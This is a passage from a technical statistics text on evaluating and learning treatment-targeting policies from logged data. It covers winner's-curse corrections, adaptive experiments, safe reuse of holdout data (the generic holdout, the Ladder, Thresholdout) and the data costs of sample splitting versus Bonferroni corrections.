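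To get a valid interval, Kitagawa and Tetenov resample the data and refit the search in each resample:

1. Draw $n$ records with replacement and recompute every rule's estimated gain.
2. Find the largest difference, over the whole class, between a rule's gain in the resample and its gain in the original data.
3. Repeat many times, take the 95th percentile of these differences, and subtract it from the chosen rule's estimated gain.

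When the treatment affects nobody, the margin for the class of cutoffs on one variable is 1.96 standard errors instead of the usual 1.645. The table uses the two-sided version, which takes the largest difference in either direction. This gives margins of \$758 and about \$817 for the two searched classes, compared with \$644 for treating everyone. These intervals are valid in large samples, but they are centred on the uncorrected estimate, which is still too high on average. They are also likely to be conservative, because their width reflects the noisiest rules in the class.

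### Logs without known probabilities

In observational data, the analyst has to estimate the probability of treatment. The regret guarantee for plain importance weighting then depends on how fast that estimate improves, which is usually slower than $1/\sqrt n$. Athey and Wager (2017), in *Efficient Policy Learning*, a paper published in 2021 as *Policy Learning with Observational Data*, restore the faster rate with doubly robust scores. In the simplest case, the score for person $i$ is

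$$\hat\Gamma_i=\hat r(x_i,1)-\hat r(x_i,0)+\frac{a_i-\hat\mu(x_i)}{\hat\mu(x_i)\,(1-\hat\mu(x_i))}\big(r_i-\hat r(x_i,a_i)\big),$$

where $\hat\mu(x)$ is the estimated probability of treatment and $\hat r$ is the reward model. The models for each person come from other people's records. The method then chooses the rule that maximizes

$$\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\big(2\pi(x_i)-1\big)\,\hat\Gamma_i ,$$

which adds the scores of people the rule treats and subtracts the scores of the rest.

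The scores can be accurate even when both models are slightly wrong, because their error depends on the product of the two models' errors. Suppose the true probability of treatment is 0.50 but the model estimates 0.45. Importance weighting then overstates a click rate of 0.10 under treatment by 0.011. If the reward model is also wrong and predicts 0.12, the doubly robust estimate is only 0.002 too low.

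Athey and Wager prove that, under regularity conditions, the regret is again of order $\sqrt{v/n}$. Their result is asymptotic, while Kitagawa and Tetenov's bound for known probabilities holds at any sample size. Doubly robust scores don't remove the winner's curse. *Producing Policy Recommendations* (2026), a survey of later work, describes the key change as replacing a known assignment rule with conditions under which the treatment effect can still be identified from the data. The usual condition is that the log contains everything that influenced both treatment and outcome. If it doesn't, the analyst needs an instrument, which affects outcomes only by changing who gets treated.

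### The learned rule and the best rule

"The value of the optimal policy" can mean $V(\hat\pi)$, the value of the learned rule, or $V(\pi_*)$, the value of the best rule in the class. The best rule's value helps a team decide whether to invest in targeting. If an upper bound on the best possible gain is below the cost of building the system, the team can decide not to build it.

The best rule is worth at least as much as the learned one, so a lower bound on $V(\hat\pi)$ is also a lower bound on $V(\pi_*)$. A lower bound on $V(\pi_*)$ can exceed $V(\hat\pi)$, so a team that reports it as a guarantee for its learned rule ignores the regret, $V(\pi_*) - V(\hat\pi)$.

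The two-sided interval of Kitagawa and Tetenov covers both the learned rule's value and the best rule's value. Suppose every rule's estimated gain is within a margin $q$ of the truth. The learned rule is then worth at least its estimate minus $q$, and the best rule is worth at least as much as the learned rule. Neither can be worth more than the learned rule's estimate plus $q$, because the best rule's estimate is no higher than the learned rule's. Narrower intervals for the best rule's value are possible, but they can be unreliable when the treatment has no effect on some people.

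### People whom the treatment doesn't affect

For a single group of people with average treatment effect $\tau$, the best rule treats the group if $\tau$ is positive, so the gain per member is $\max(\tau,0)$. The natural estimate of this gain is $\max(\hat\tau,0)$, where $\hat\tau$ is the estimated effect. If $\hat\tau$ is normally distributed around a true effect of zero, the estimated gain is positive half the time and zero otherwise, so on average it is 0.40 standard errors too high.

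As with the bootstrap correction at ties, collecting more data doesn't fix this. The bias is 0.08 standard errors if the true effect is one standard error above zero, and below 0.01 if it is two above. To choose the right correction for such a target, which statisticians call irregular, an analyst would need to know the effect to within a fraction of a standard error, and the data can't provide that precision.

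Learning and evaluating a rule on the same data gives a valid interval in large samples if the best rule is unique and the class is suitably limited. The interval fails when many rules are tied because they differ only in how they treat people the treatment doesn't affect. The cause is the kink in the maximum, which also makes tied policies a problem in sequential decisions. Wei points out that smoothing an already maximized value function doesn't generally remove the irregularity at ties.

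### Learning on the past and evaluating on the next record

Alexander Luedtke and Mark van der Laan proposed a way around the problem in 2016. Whitehouse, Brunskill and Syrgkanis (2026), in *Inference on the Value of Policy Improvement in Adaptive Experiments*, describe the method and extend it. The analyst puts the records in order and goes through them once:

1. Learn a rule from the first $t-1$ records.
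2. Estimate the value of that rule from record $t$ alone, using a doubly robust score.
3. Average these estimates over all $t$, with weights inversely proportional to their standard deviations.

Record $t$ had no influence on the rule it evaluates. As in Wei's method for sequences, the average error is then approximately normal even if the learned rules keep switching between tied optima. The remaining difference from the best rule's value is regret:

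$$\text{estimate}-V(\pi_*)=\text{average error}-\text{average regret}.$$

The interval is centred correctly only if the average regret becomes negligible compared with the standard error. A regret of $c/\sqrt t$ after $t$ records isn't small enough, because its average over $n$ records is about $2c/\sqrt n$, which shrinks no faster than the standard error. The 2016 paper required the regret to shrink faster than $1/\sqrt n$ with high probability. Luedtke and van der Laan corrected this condition in 2021, because the proof requires the expected regret to shrink that fast.

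This requirement is compatible with the proof that no method can guarantee a regret below a multiple of $\sqrt{v/n}$, because that proof allows the hardest problem to change with the sample size, so that treatment effects are always about as small as the noise. In one fixed population, an effect is either exactly zero, in which case a mistake adds no regret, or large enough to detect once the log is big enough. Whitehouse and colleagues prove that the expected regret of welfare maximization shrinks faster than the standard error in any fixed population that meets their conditions. They can't say how large a log has to be before this happens.

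Because regret is never negative, the estimate tends to be too low in small samples. Its lower limit is then conservative, but its upper limit may fall below the value of the best rule, so a team should be somewhat cautious about using the upper limit to rule out a worthwhile gain.

### Logs from adaptive experiments

Many logs come from systems that learned while they ran. A bandit algorithm, for example, shows an article more often if its early results were good. Later assignment probabilities depend on earlier rewards, so the records aren't independent.

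Hadad, Hirshberg and colleagues (2019), in *Confidence Intervals for Policy Evaluation in Adaptive Experiments*, illustrate the consequences with two equally good treatments. The experiment assigns them by coin flip in its first half, then gives 90% of people in the second half the treatment that looks better. The ordinary average for each treatment is too low, because a treatment with unlucky early results gets few later records to offset them, whereas lucky early results are diluted by many more records.

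Importance weighting with the probability in force at each step removes this bias, but the estimate is no longer normally distributed. If outcomes have mean zero and variance one and the experiment has $T$ people, the standard error for a treatment is about $1.25/\sqrt T$ when the treatment was favoured and $2.45/\sqrt T$ when it wasn't. Over repeated experiments, the estimate's distribution is a mixture of these two cases. Hadad and colleagues restore normality by weighting the steps according to the assignment probabilities, so that an estimate's total variance becomes predictable. Their method covers policies fixed in advance, and its estimates can also be used to compute the intervals for a winner from a finite list.

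Random data splitting is unsafe with such a log because the actions in one part may depend on rewards in the other, which would make a policy learned on the first part dependent on the second. The one-pass method of Luedtke and van der Laan suits this setting because it learns on earlier records and evaluates on later ones, following the order in which the experiment's decisions were made.

Whitehouse and colleagues adapt that method to estimate the value of policy improvement, $\max_{\pi\in\Pi}V(\pi)-V(q)$, where $q$ is a baseline policy. At each step, they learn a rule by weighted welfare maximization, giving less weight to later records because they have larger importance weights. They then evaluate the rule on the next record by importance weighting. A version that needs less computation learns a new rule only when the log has grown by a fixed proportion.

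Their normal approximation doesn't require a unique best rule, but it has other conditions:

- People are independent draws from a population that doesn't change during the experiment.
- The system recorded its assignment probabilities, and every treatment always had some chance.
- The smallest probability at step $t$ falls in proportion to $t^{-\alpha}$, for some $\alpha$ below 1.
- Outcomes lie in a known range and are never fully determined by a person's characteristics.
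- The class of rules has a finite VC dimension, and the possible logging policies aren't too complex.
- The comparison with the baseline is noisy enough at every step. A baseline that gives every treatment a fixed minimum probability guarantees this.

Standard upper-confidence-bound algorithms and plain Thompson sampling violate the third condition, because they can make an action's probability zero or let it approach zero too quickly. A team can prevent this by setting a minimum probability before the experiment, but a low minimum increases the number of records needed. The standard error shrinks in proportion to $n^{(\alpha-1)/2}$, so halving it takes 16 times as many records at $\alpha=0.5$, compared with four times at $\alpha=0$.

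Whitehouse and colleagues tested the method on simulated data in which treatment had no effect on 30% of people. When the same records were used for learning and evaluation, nominal 95% intervals contained the true value only 51% to 66% of the time, and this coverage did not improve as the log grew from 2,000 to 15,000 records. For $\alpha$ up to 0.25, the new method and splitting the log in half by time both had coverage close to 95%, but splitting gave wider intervals. At $\alpha=0.5$, the new method's coverage fell to between 77% and 82%.

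A second test used ratings of jokes, with one joke entered twice to create a tie. Reusing the same records gave coverage of 2% to 10%. The average estimate ranged from 2.46 to 3.73, while the true value was about 2.20.

### Job-search help in Jordan

Whitehouse and colleagues also reanalysed an experiment by Stefano Caria and coauthors, which offered job-search help to Syrian refugees and Jordanian citizens. An adaptive algorithm assigned each person to a cash transfer, information about interviews, a behavioural nudge or a control group, always giving each option at least a 5% chance of being chosen. The original analysis used a Bayesian model that assumes a unique best treatment for each type of person. The table gives the estimated gain in employment, in percentage points with 95% intervals, from targeting treatments compared with assigning everyone to the control group.

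| Group | Method | 6 weeks | 2 months | 4 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | One-pass | 0.3 (−2.0 to 2.5) | 2.1 (−1.5 to 5.7) | −0.1 (−2.7 to 2.5) |
| Everyone | Bayesian | 1.7 (0.1 to 3.3) | 4.4 (2.0 to 6.9) | 2.7 (0.6 to 4.9) |
| Jordanians | One-pass | −0.1 (−3.0 to 2.9) | −1.8 (−6.1 to 2.6) | −2.5 (−5.5 to 0.6) |
| Jordanians | Bayesian | 1.9 (−0.4 to 4.3) | 1.8 (−0.9 to 4.7) | 1.0 (−2.1 to 4.2) |
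| Syrians | One-pass | 0.3 (−2.7 to 3.3) | 7.1 (1.3 to 13.0) | 3.4 (−0.7 to 7.5) |
| Syrians | Bayesian | 1.5 (−0.7 to 3.9) | 8.3 (4.1 to 12.6) | 5.0 (1.5 to 8.7) |

For the whole population, the one-pass estimates are 1.4 to 2.8 points lower than the Bayesian ones. The Bayesian figures may be too high because of the winner's curse, and the one-pass figures may be too low because they include rules learned from little data. The experiment can't separate these explanations.

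Whitehouse and colleagues emphasize the gain for Syrians after two months, the only gain whose one-pass interval excludes zero. But it is the most favourable of nine comparisons, and a Bonferroni correction for all nine raises its one-sided p-value from about 0.009 to about 0.08. The Bayesian result for the same group is in the same direction, but it comes from the same participants, so it isn't independent confirmation.

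## Reusing the same evaluation data many times

When a policy's test result is disappointing, a team will usually revise the policy and test it again. New records are rarely available, so each evaluation uses the same test set. This is adaptive data analysis, in which later analyses depend on earlier results from the same data. The textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) advises keeping the test set in a "vault" until the end of the analysis, because reuse appears to invalidate the guarantees of a held-out test.

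### Why counting the policies tried is not enough

In the earlier example with ten equally common types of visitor, the engineers trained a rule on the test data. Suppose they instead start with any rule that gives each type one action and evaluate it on the 10,000 test records. They then change the action for one type, evaluate the rule again, and keep the change if the estimate rises. Trying all nine alternatives for each of the ten types takes 90 more evaluations. Every rule still has a true value of 0.10. If the engineers apply a union bound for the 91 rules they tested, a rule needs an estimate of about 0.133 to pass. Their final rule has an average estimate of about 0.15, so it nearly always passes.

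The correction would be valid if the engineers had written down all 91 rules in advance. But each rule depends on the earlier results, and with a different log they would have kept different changes. Their procedure always ends at the rule with the highest estimate, just as direct training does, so they need the same union bound over all $10^{10}$ rules.

Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Preserving Statistical Validity in Adaptive Data Analysis*, point out that it is often impractical to list everything an analyst would have done with different data. The alternative is to limit what the team learns from each evaluation, so that its next policy can't depend much on chance patterns in the test set.

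### Revealing only whether a policy passed

In *The Generic Holdout*, Nakkiran and Błasiok (2018) limit each answer to a single bit. The team develops a policy on other records, submits it for a test on the reserved ones, and learns only whether it passed. If the policy fails, the team can revise it and submit it again.

Suppose the team will submit at most $s$ policies and stop at the first pass. When it submits the tenth, all it has learned from the test set is that nine policies failed. It would have submitted the same tenth policy after nine failures on any other test set, so the sequence of policies doesn't depend on the test data, and a union bound over $s$ policies is enough. In the running example, a team can submit up to 100 successive revisions and require 133 rewarded matches, the same number as for a list of 100 fixed in advance.

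Continuing after a pass creates more possible paths. If the team stops after $k$ passes and runs each test at level $p$, Nakkiran and Błasiok prove that

$$\Pr(\text{any false pass})\le s^k p .$$

With 100 submissions and $k=2$, a total risk of 5% requires testing each policy at a level of 0.000005.

The method doesn't show the team how to improve a failed policy. It also requires discipline, because even a remark that a policy "only just failed" breaks the guarantee. Nakkiran and Błasiok suggest that journals could hold the reserved data for researchers, and a company could entrust it to someone outside the team. A pass doesn't estimate the policy's value, so Nakkiran and Błasiok recommend another reserved set for that. A team that stops at the first pass can also look at that policy's lower bound at level $\delta/s$, because the union bound covers it.

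### Revealing a score only when it improves

On the machine-learning competition site Kaggle, participants submit predicted labels, and a public leaderboard scores them on part of the test data. *The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) describes an easy way to exploit the leaderboard when there are two possible labels. A participant submits $k$ random lists of labels, keeps those that score at least 50%, and combines them by majority vote. The combined list beats 50% by an amount of order $\sqrt{k/n}$ on the $n$ leaderboard records, but is no better than guessing on new data.

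Their remedy, the Ladder, releases a new score only if it beats the previous best by a margin $\eta$. Written for scores between 0 and 1 where higher is better, the rule is

$$R_t=\begin{cases}\hat V(\pi_t)\ \text{rounded to a multiple of }\eta & \text{if }\hat V(\pi_t)>R_{t-1}+\eta,\\ R_{t-1} & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

The released score can rise only about $1/\eta$ times. A list of which submissions raised the score, and to what value, describes everything a participant has learned. After $t$ submissions, there are at most $2^{(1/\eta+2)\log_2(4t/\eta)}$ possible lists, and the proof applies a union bound to all of them. With a good choice of $\eta$, the released score is within about $(\log(kn)/n)^{1/3}$ of the true value of the best of $k$ submissions, up to a constant.

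This guarantee is weak for a small test set. With 100 submissions and 10,000 records that need no weighting, the proof gives a maximum error of about 0.15 at 95% confidence, compared with 0.02 for a list fixed in advance. The guarantee is also weaker when there are several users. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) finds that a participant with $M$ accounts raises the number of records needed for an error of $\varepsilon$ to about $M/\varepsilon^3$. By the same reasoning, five analysts who share their results and each keep a separate Ladder on the same test set need about five times as much data.

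In experiments, Blum and Hardt used a version that releases a score when the improvement exceeds one standard error. Under an attack on 4,000 simulated labels, it was only slightly biased, while Kaggle's method was strongly biased. It ranked 1,785 real submissions to a Kaggle competition nearly the same way Kaggle did. Blum and Hardt describe its significance test as mainly heuristic, so the proof doesn't cover this version.

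### The reusable holdout

A team may also want an estimate for every policy, including those that don't set a new record. *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) presents an algorithm for this called Thresholdout. The team has full access to the training set but can query the test set, or holdout, only through the algorithm. The team sets a threshold $T$, a noise level $\sigma$ and a budget $B$. The noise comes from the Laplace distribution, which is symmetric around zero with exponential tails, and $\mathrm{Lap}(b)$ denotes a draw with scale $b$.

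1. Set a noisy threshold $\hat T=T+\mathrm{Lap}(2\sigma)$.
2. For each policy, compute its estimate on the training set and on the test set.
3. If the two differ by no more than $\hat T+\mathrm{Lap}(4\sigma)$, return the training estimate.
4. Otherwise return the test estimate plus $\mathrm{Lap}(\sigma)$, reduce the budget by one and draw a new noisy threshold.
5. Stop answering when the budget runs out.

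(The paper's introduction has the noisy answer coming from the training set, but the pseudocode and the proof use the test set.)

Suppose $T=0.02$ and the noise is small. A rule with estimates of 0.130 on the training data and 0.101 on the test data gets an answer near 0.101 and uses up one unit of the budget. A revised rule with estimates of 0.115 and 0.104 gets the answer 0.115 and uses none of the budget, but the team learns only that the two estimates roughly agree. Since such an answer can be too high by about $T$, the team can't use it to prove an improvement smaller than that.

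The guarantee covers $m$ queries, each asking for the average over the population of some quantity between 0 and 1. With probability at least $1-\beta$, every answer is within $\tau$ of the true value until $B$ of the queries have had training estimates that were wrong by more than $\tau/2$. This requires a test set of size

$$n\;\ge\;C\,\frac{\ln(m/\beta)}{\tau^2}\,\min\Big\{B,\ \sqrt{B\,\ln\!\big(\ln(m/\beta)/\tau\big)}\Big\},$$

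where $C$ is a constant. The total number of queries enters only through its logarithm, so the main cost comes from queries that overfit the training set.

The proof relies on differential privacy, a definition from research on protecting personal data. An algorithm is $\varepsilon$-differentially private if changing one record changes the probability of any output by at most a factor of $e^\varepsilon$. Anything the team computes from such outputs, including its next policy, is also $\varepsilon$-differentially private. This limits overfitting because a policy overfits by matching the particular records in the test set, and changing any one record would barely change which policies the team is likely to choose. For a query chosen this way with $\varepsilon\le\tau$, the probability that the test average differs from the true value by $\tau$ or more is at most $6e^{-\tau^2n}$. Each noisy answer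 adds to $\varepsilon$, so the budget is limited.

In their main experiment, Dwork and colleagues gave a simulated analyst 10,000 training records and 10,000 test records, each with 10,000 random attributes. The labels were also random, so no classifier could be expected to exceed 50% accuracy on new data. The analyst selected attributes whose correlation with the label was large enough in both sets and had the same sign, then combined the 500 with the largest training correlations into a classifier. Its accuracy was over 63% on both sets. With Thresholdout and $T=0.04$, the classifier didn't overfit the test set, and the reported accuracy was off by at most about 0.04. When 20 attributes actually predicted the label, the analyst still found a good classifier.

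The experiment used less strict settings than the proof requires. For 100 queries, a tolerance of 0.05, a budget of ten and $\beta=0.05$, the proof's constants require about 55 million test records, compared with about 1,700 for a fixed list of 100 queries. Dwork and colleagues don't intend these constants for direct use and note that tighter ones are possible. The theorem is more useful as evidence that safe reuse is possible than as a guide to choosing settings.

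### How many adaptive queries are possible

For $m$ queries fixed in advance, the number of records needed grows with $\log m$. If each query is adaptive, meaning it can depend on earlier answers, and uses fresh records, the number grows with $m$. In their paper on statistical validity, Dwork and colleagues show that adding independent noise to every answer reduces this growth to roughly $\sqrt m$, so $n$ records can support about $n^2$ adaptive queries.

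Steinke and Ullman (2014), in *Interactive Fingerprinting Codes and the Hardness of Preventing False Discovery*, prove that no computationally efficient method can do substantially better in general. The best earlier limit was about $n^3$ questions. The proof makes a standard cryptographic assumption and requires data with many dimensions. It constructs an analyst who knows the true distribution and asks encrypted questions. The analyst uses the answers to work out which records are in the sample, then asks a question for which the sample is misleading. If the number of dimensions is of order $n^2$, the limit holds even for methods with unlimited computing power.

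With 10,000 records, $n^2$ is 100 million, far more policies than a team would evaluate by hand, so the accuracy of each answer is a more serious constraint. The $n^2$ limit holds even for methods that answer only a fixed share of the questions accurately, provided that share is more than half. The Ladder and the generic holdout avoid the limit because they don't try to estimate every policy's value.

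### What importance weights do to these guarantees

The guarantee for Thresholdout assumes quantities between 0 and 1, but a weighted reward can be as large as the largest weight, $w_{\max}$. The derivation below extends the guarantee to weighted rewards using a general result from the Thresholdout paper. Suppose that changing one record can change an estimate by at most $c$, and that a $\tau/(cn)$-differentially private algorithm chose what to estimate. Then, unless $\tau$ is very small, the estimate is too high by at least $\tau$ with probability at most $\exp\!\big(-3\tau^2/(4c^2n)\big)$.

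With rewards between 0 and 1, one record can change an importance-weighted estimate by at most $w_{\max}/n$. Substituting this for $c$ gives

$$\Pr\big(\hat V_{\mathrm{IW}}(\pi)-V(\pi)\ge\tau\big)\;\le\;\exp\!\left(-\frac{3\,\tau^2 n}{4\,w_{\max}^2}\right),\qquad \varepsilon=\frac{\tau}{w_{\max}} .$$

To keep the same guarantee, the number of records must grow with the square of the largest weight. The table compares this with the number needed for an ordinary estimate of one fixed policy whose true value is 0.10. Both columns give multiples of the number needed with a weight of 1.

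| Probability of the favoured action in the log | Largest weight | One fixed policy | Worst-case guarantee for reuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.1 | 10 | 11 | 100 |
| 0.01 | 100 | 111 | 10,000 |

The worst-case guarantee requires more data because it ignores how rarely the large weights occur. For ten-step episodes with four actions chosen at random, the largest weight is about a million, which multiplies the number of records needed by about $10^{12}$. Capping the weights reduces this multiple and keeps a lower bound valid if rewards are never negative. Weighted importance sampling doesn't solve the problem, because one record can determine the whole estimate if all other weights are close to zero, however large the log is.

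The generic holdout avoids this penalty because it works with any valid test of a single policy. Large weights still make each test less precise, but reusing the test set requires only a union bound correction beyond that. This makes pass-or-fail answers much more practical than noisy estimates for logged data.

### Stable selection on the whole log

Differential privacy can also protect a single automated selection. SNPL, the method of Cho and colleagues that shortlists policies by noisy scores, uses the same definition under the name of algorithmic stability. If the shortlisting is $\varepsilon$-stable, the team can compute joint bounds on the same records, but at a stricter level:

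$$\alpha'=(\alpha-\delta_0)\,\exp\!\Big(-\tfrac{n\varepsilon^2}{2}-\varepsilon\sqrt{\tfrac{n\ln(2/\delta_0)}{2}}\Big),$$

where $\alpha$ is the allowed error rate and $\delta_0$ is any number between 0 and $\alpha$. The experiments used $\varepsilon=0.1/\sqrt n$, which gives the earlier figure of about 8% for $\alpha=10\%$. Each further round of shortlisting adds another $\varepsilon$. By the same formula, ten rounds before the team computes any bounds would reduce the level to about 1.1%.

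SNPL had mixed results against data splitting. In the text-message experiment with 1,000 records and asymptotic bounds, SNPL found a passing policy about 30 percentage points more often than the best alternative. With 500 records or fewer, up to 44% of the policies returned by splitting with 75% of the data for selection violated a requirement, while SNPL made no errors. The 44% isn't directly comparable with the 10% limit, which counts all runs, including those that return no new policy. In the synthetic problem with clearer differences and 2,500 candidates, splitting with 25% of the data for selection passed a policy in 51% of simulations, compared with 20% for SNPL, and splitting's average gain was about twice as large.

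The noise SNPL needs is roughly inversely proportional to the smallest logging probability. The noise was already large in the text-message experiment, where each treatment had a 50% chance of being assigned. It would be about five times as large if the smallest probability were 10%.

### Did benchmark users overfit?

Researchers have reused some image-recognition test sets for years, which provides a check on these worst-case results. In *Do CIFAR-10 Classifiers Generalize to CIFAR-10?* (2018) and *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), Recht and coauthors built new test sets by closely following the original procedures. Accuracy fell on the new images, but each percentage point gained on the old test set corresponded to more than one point on the new one. Overfitting through reuse should have hurt the later models most, so Recht and coauthors attribute the drop to slightly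 harder images.

The evidence from Kaggle is similar. In 2015, Dwork and colleagues cited its competitions as clear evidence that reusing evaluation data leads to overfitting. But Roelofs and coauthors studied many Kaggle competitions in 2019 and found little sign of substantial overfitting, according to *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization* (2025). *AI Competitions Provide the Gold Standard for Empirical Rigor in GenAI Evaluation* (2025) adds that public scores predicted the ranking on private data remarkably well.

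One explanation, from Blum and Hardt, is that participants who only check whether a submission is well above their previous best are effectively using the Ladder. *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (2019) points to similarity between models as another, and cites evidence that having many classes also helps.

Several of these conditions are less favourable in policy evaluation. An image benchmark scores every model on every image, so with 10,000 images and 90% accuracy, the standard error is 0.3 percentage points. A deterministic policy evaluated from the portal's 10,000 records has a standard error of one percentage point on a click rate of 10%. When models make the same mistakes, the sampling errors in their estimated accuracies are correlated and largely cancel in a comparison. These errors cancel less for policies that choose different actions, because their estimates depend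 on different records. A correct ranking also isn't enough for a team that has to show an improvement over its current system.

Automated searches are a closer comparison and are less reassuring. *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization* finds some overfitting from tuning in about 40% of searches. When Saito and Nomura used logged data to search over 1,000 policies, the validation scores were far too high in all three settings. The benchmark results are good evidence that people can often reuse a large, unweighted test set without much harm, but weak evidence that the same is true of a small log with large weights.

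### Error budgets for a growing log

If new records keep arriving, a team can test each revision on records collected after it wrote that revision. It still needs an error budget, because testing each of $k$ revisions at level $\delta$ only limits the total risk to $k\delta$. One option is to test the $j$th policy at level

$$\delta_j=\frac{\delta}{j(j+1)},$$

since these levels never add up to more than $\delta$, however many revisions follow. With $\delta=0.05$, the first policy gets 2.5%, the second 0.83% and the tenth 0.045%.

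Zhao, De Stefani and colleagues (2016), in *Controlling False Discoveries During Interactive Data Exploration*, built procedures of this kind into a tool that tests hypotheses as the user explores the data. The procedures aim to limit the share of discoveries that are false, rather than the chance of any error. Dwork and colleagues warn that such sequential procedures depend on each test remaining valid given the earlier results, so an error budget alone doesn't protect a team that revises policies freely on the same records.

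The team may also be tempted to check the same policy repeatedly as the log grows. If it computes an ordinary 95% lower bound at ten equally spaced points, the chance that at least one of the ten bounds exceeds the true value is about 17%. An anytime-valid bound holds at all sample sizes at once, so the team can check whenever it likes and stop when the result is good enough.

The logarithmic-smoothing bound of Sakhi and colleagues can be extended in this way by a short derivation. For a fixed policy and a fixed $\lambda>0$, consider the running product

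$$M_t=\prod_{i=1}^t(1+\lambda w_ir_i)\,e^{-\lambda V(\pi)} .$$

Given the earlier records, each factor has a mean of at most 1. By Ville's inequality, a version of Markov's inequality for such products, the probability that $M_t$ ever reaches $1/\delta$ is at most $\delta$. Taking logarithms shows that with probability at least $1-\delta$, for every $t$ at once,

$$V(\pi)\;\ge\;\frac1t\sum_{i=1}^t\frac1\lambda\ln(1+\lambda w_ir_i)-\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{\lambda t} .$$

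The proof requires correct logging probabilities, full support, nonnegative rewards and a population that doesn't change. The logging policy may depend on earlier records. With $\lambda=0.025$, it would typically take about 17,000 records to show that a deterministic policy worth 0.12 in the running example is worth more than 0.10. With an ordinary bound and a single look, about 8,000 would be enough.

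The engineers can combine the two ideas by starting each new policy's product at the next record to arrive and testing the policy at level $\delta_j$. Each new record can then count towards every policy that already exists, and the total risk stays below $\delta$ whatever the engineers have seen. The portal's log is fixed, but the engineers can imitate the arrival of new records by opening their reserved records in batches. The policies they write last will have the fewest records left for their tests.

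## What each remedy costs in data

This section compares remedies for the winner's curse by how many records each needs to certify the same true improvement. The baseline is the number needed to test a single policy that the team chose in advance. The calculations use a one-sided error rate of 5% and 80% power, so the improvement has an 80% chance of passing the test.

### The cost of the test alone

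A policy passes if its estimated gain over the baseline, measured in standard errors, exceeds the test's critical value. To pass in 80% of logs, its true gain has to be 0.84 standard errors above that value. A single test at the 5% level has a critical value of 1.645, so the true gain has to be 1.645 + 0.842 = 2.49 standard errors. With a Bonferroni correction for 100 candidates, the critical value is 3.29 and the true gain has to be 4.13 standard errors.

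The standard error shrinks with the square root of the number of records, so the number needed grows with the square of these sums:

$$\text{data multiplier}=\left(\frac{z_{\delta/m}+0.842}{1.645+0.842}\right)^2,$$

where $z_{\delta/m}$ is the critical value at level $\delta/m$. For 100 candidates, this is 17.07/6.18, or about 2.8. If the team instead tests one policy on a share $f$ of the log, the multiplier is simply $1/f$.

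| Test | Critical value | Records needed, relative to one fixed policy |
|---|---|---|
| One policy, full log | 1.64 | 1 |
| Bonferroni, 2 candidates | 1.96 | 1.27 |
| Bonferroni, 10 candidates | 2.58 | 1.9 |
| Bonferroni, 100 candidates | 3.29 | 2.8 |
| Bonferroni, 1,000 candidates | 3.89 | 3.6 |
| One policy, 80% of the log (20/80 split) | 1.64 | 1.25 |
| One policy, half of the log (50/50 split) | 1.64 | 2 |

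Under Bonferroni, each tenfold increase in the number of candidates adds slightly fewer records than one fixed policy needs. A 50/50 split needs as many records as Bonferroni over about 13 candidates, and a 20/80 split needs as many as Bonferroni over about two.

This comparison assumes that nobody trained the candidates on the log. If they were trained on it, Bonferroni on the full log has to count every policy the training could have produced. *Automatic Statistical Test for Rationally Expressible Algorithms by Selective Inference* (2026) uses this kind of correction as a benchmark for tests on features that an algorithm selected. With $d$ features there are $2^d$ possible selections, and the correction is extremely conservative because the algorithm could have made only a small fraction of them. For 20 features the multiplier is 6.2, so a 50/50 split needs much less data.

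### The cost of a worse choice

The multipliers of 1.25 and 2 account only for the smaller test set. *Automatic Statistical Test for Rationally Expressible Algorithms by Selective Inference* points out that splitting also weakens the selection.

To calculate that second cost in the running example, suppose one of 100 candidates has a true value of 0.13 and the other 99 have 0.10. For simplicity, every estimate from the full log has a standard error of 0.01, and the errors are independent and normal. The team picks the candidate with the highest estimate and tests whether its true value is above 0.10. If the team had known in advance which candidate to test, it would have needed about 6,900 records for 80% power.

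| Selection / test share | Chance of picking the best, 10,000 records | Chance of picking and certifying it | Records for an 80% chance of both | Relative to one fixed policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full log for both, Bonferroni | 68% | 38% | 19,000 | 2.8 |
| 20 / 80 | 14% | 12% | 65,000 | 9.4 |
| 50 / 50 | 36% | 25% | 27,500 | 4.0 |
| 60 / 40 | 44% | 26% | 26,000 | 3.8 |
| 80 / 20 | 57% | 22% | 35,000 | 5.1 |

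For the test alone, an equal split needs fewer records than Bonferroni over 100 candidates. When the team also has to find the right policy, the equal split needs about 45% more records than Bonferroni. The 20/80 split needs the fewest records for testing alone but by far the most for both tasks, because 2,000 records provide little evidence about which of 100 policies is best.

Guo and Romano (2017), in *Analysis of error control in large scale two-stage multiple hypothesis testing*, similarly find that even the best split can only match Bonferroni for very large numbers of independent tests. They propose a method that does better than both by selecting and testing on the full data. It selects hypotheses by the sum of the squared observations and tests them with a t-statistic. For normal data with no effect, these two quantities are independent, so the selection doesn't bias the test. They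 aren't independent for importance-weighted rewards, most of which are zero, so the method isn't suitable for the portal's log.

Simulations by Yin and Small (2026), in *Optimal Sample Splitting for Observational Studies*, support the same conclusion. They tested 1,000 outcomes, 100 of which had a real effect, in matched pairs of treated and untreated people. In the setting equivalent to a randomized experiment, a Bonferroni correction using all 200 pairs detected 35% of the real effects. Shortlisting outcomes on one part of the data and testing them on the other detected 31%, even at the best split fraction. With 1,000 pairs, the figures were 60% and 57%.

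### Similar candidates

Both remedies need less data when the estimates are correlated. If all 100 estimates have pairwise correlations of 0.9, the joint critical value is 2.37 and the test's data multiplier falls from 2.8 to 1.7. A 50/50 split then needs as much data as the joint correction only at about 2,500 candidates, instead of 13.

Correlation also makes selection easier, because shared errors don't affect which candidate wins. In the example with one policy worth 0.13, a correlation of 0.9 changes the ranking:

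| Method, 10,000 records | Independent estimates | Every correlation 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| Full log, Bonferroni | 38% | 39% |
| Full log, joint critical value | 38% | 74% |
| 50/50 split | 25% | 68% |
| 20/80 split | 12% | 80% |

The 20/80 split now does best, because 2,000 records are enough to identify the best policy about 94% of the time. However, such a large gain is unusual among near-copies, because two policies that differ on only 10% of visits would need click rates 30 percentage points apart on those visits to differ by 0.03 overall.

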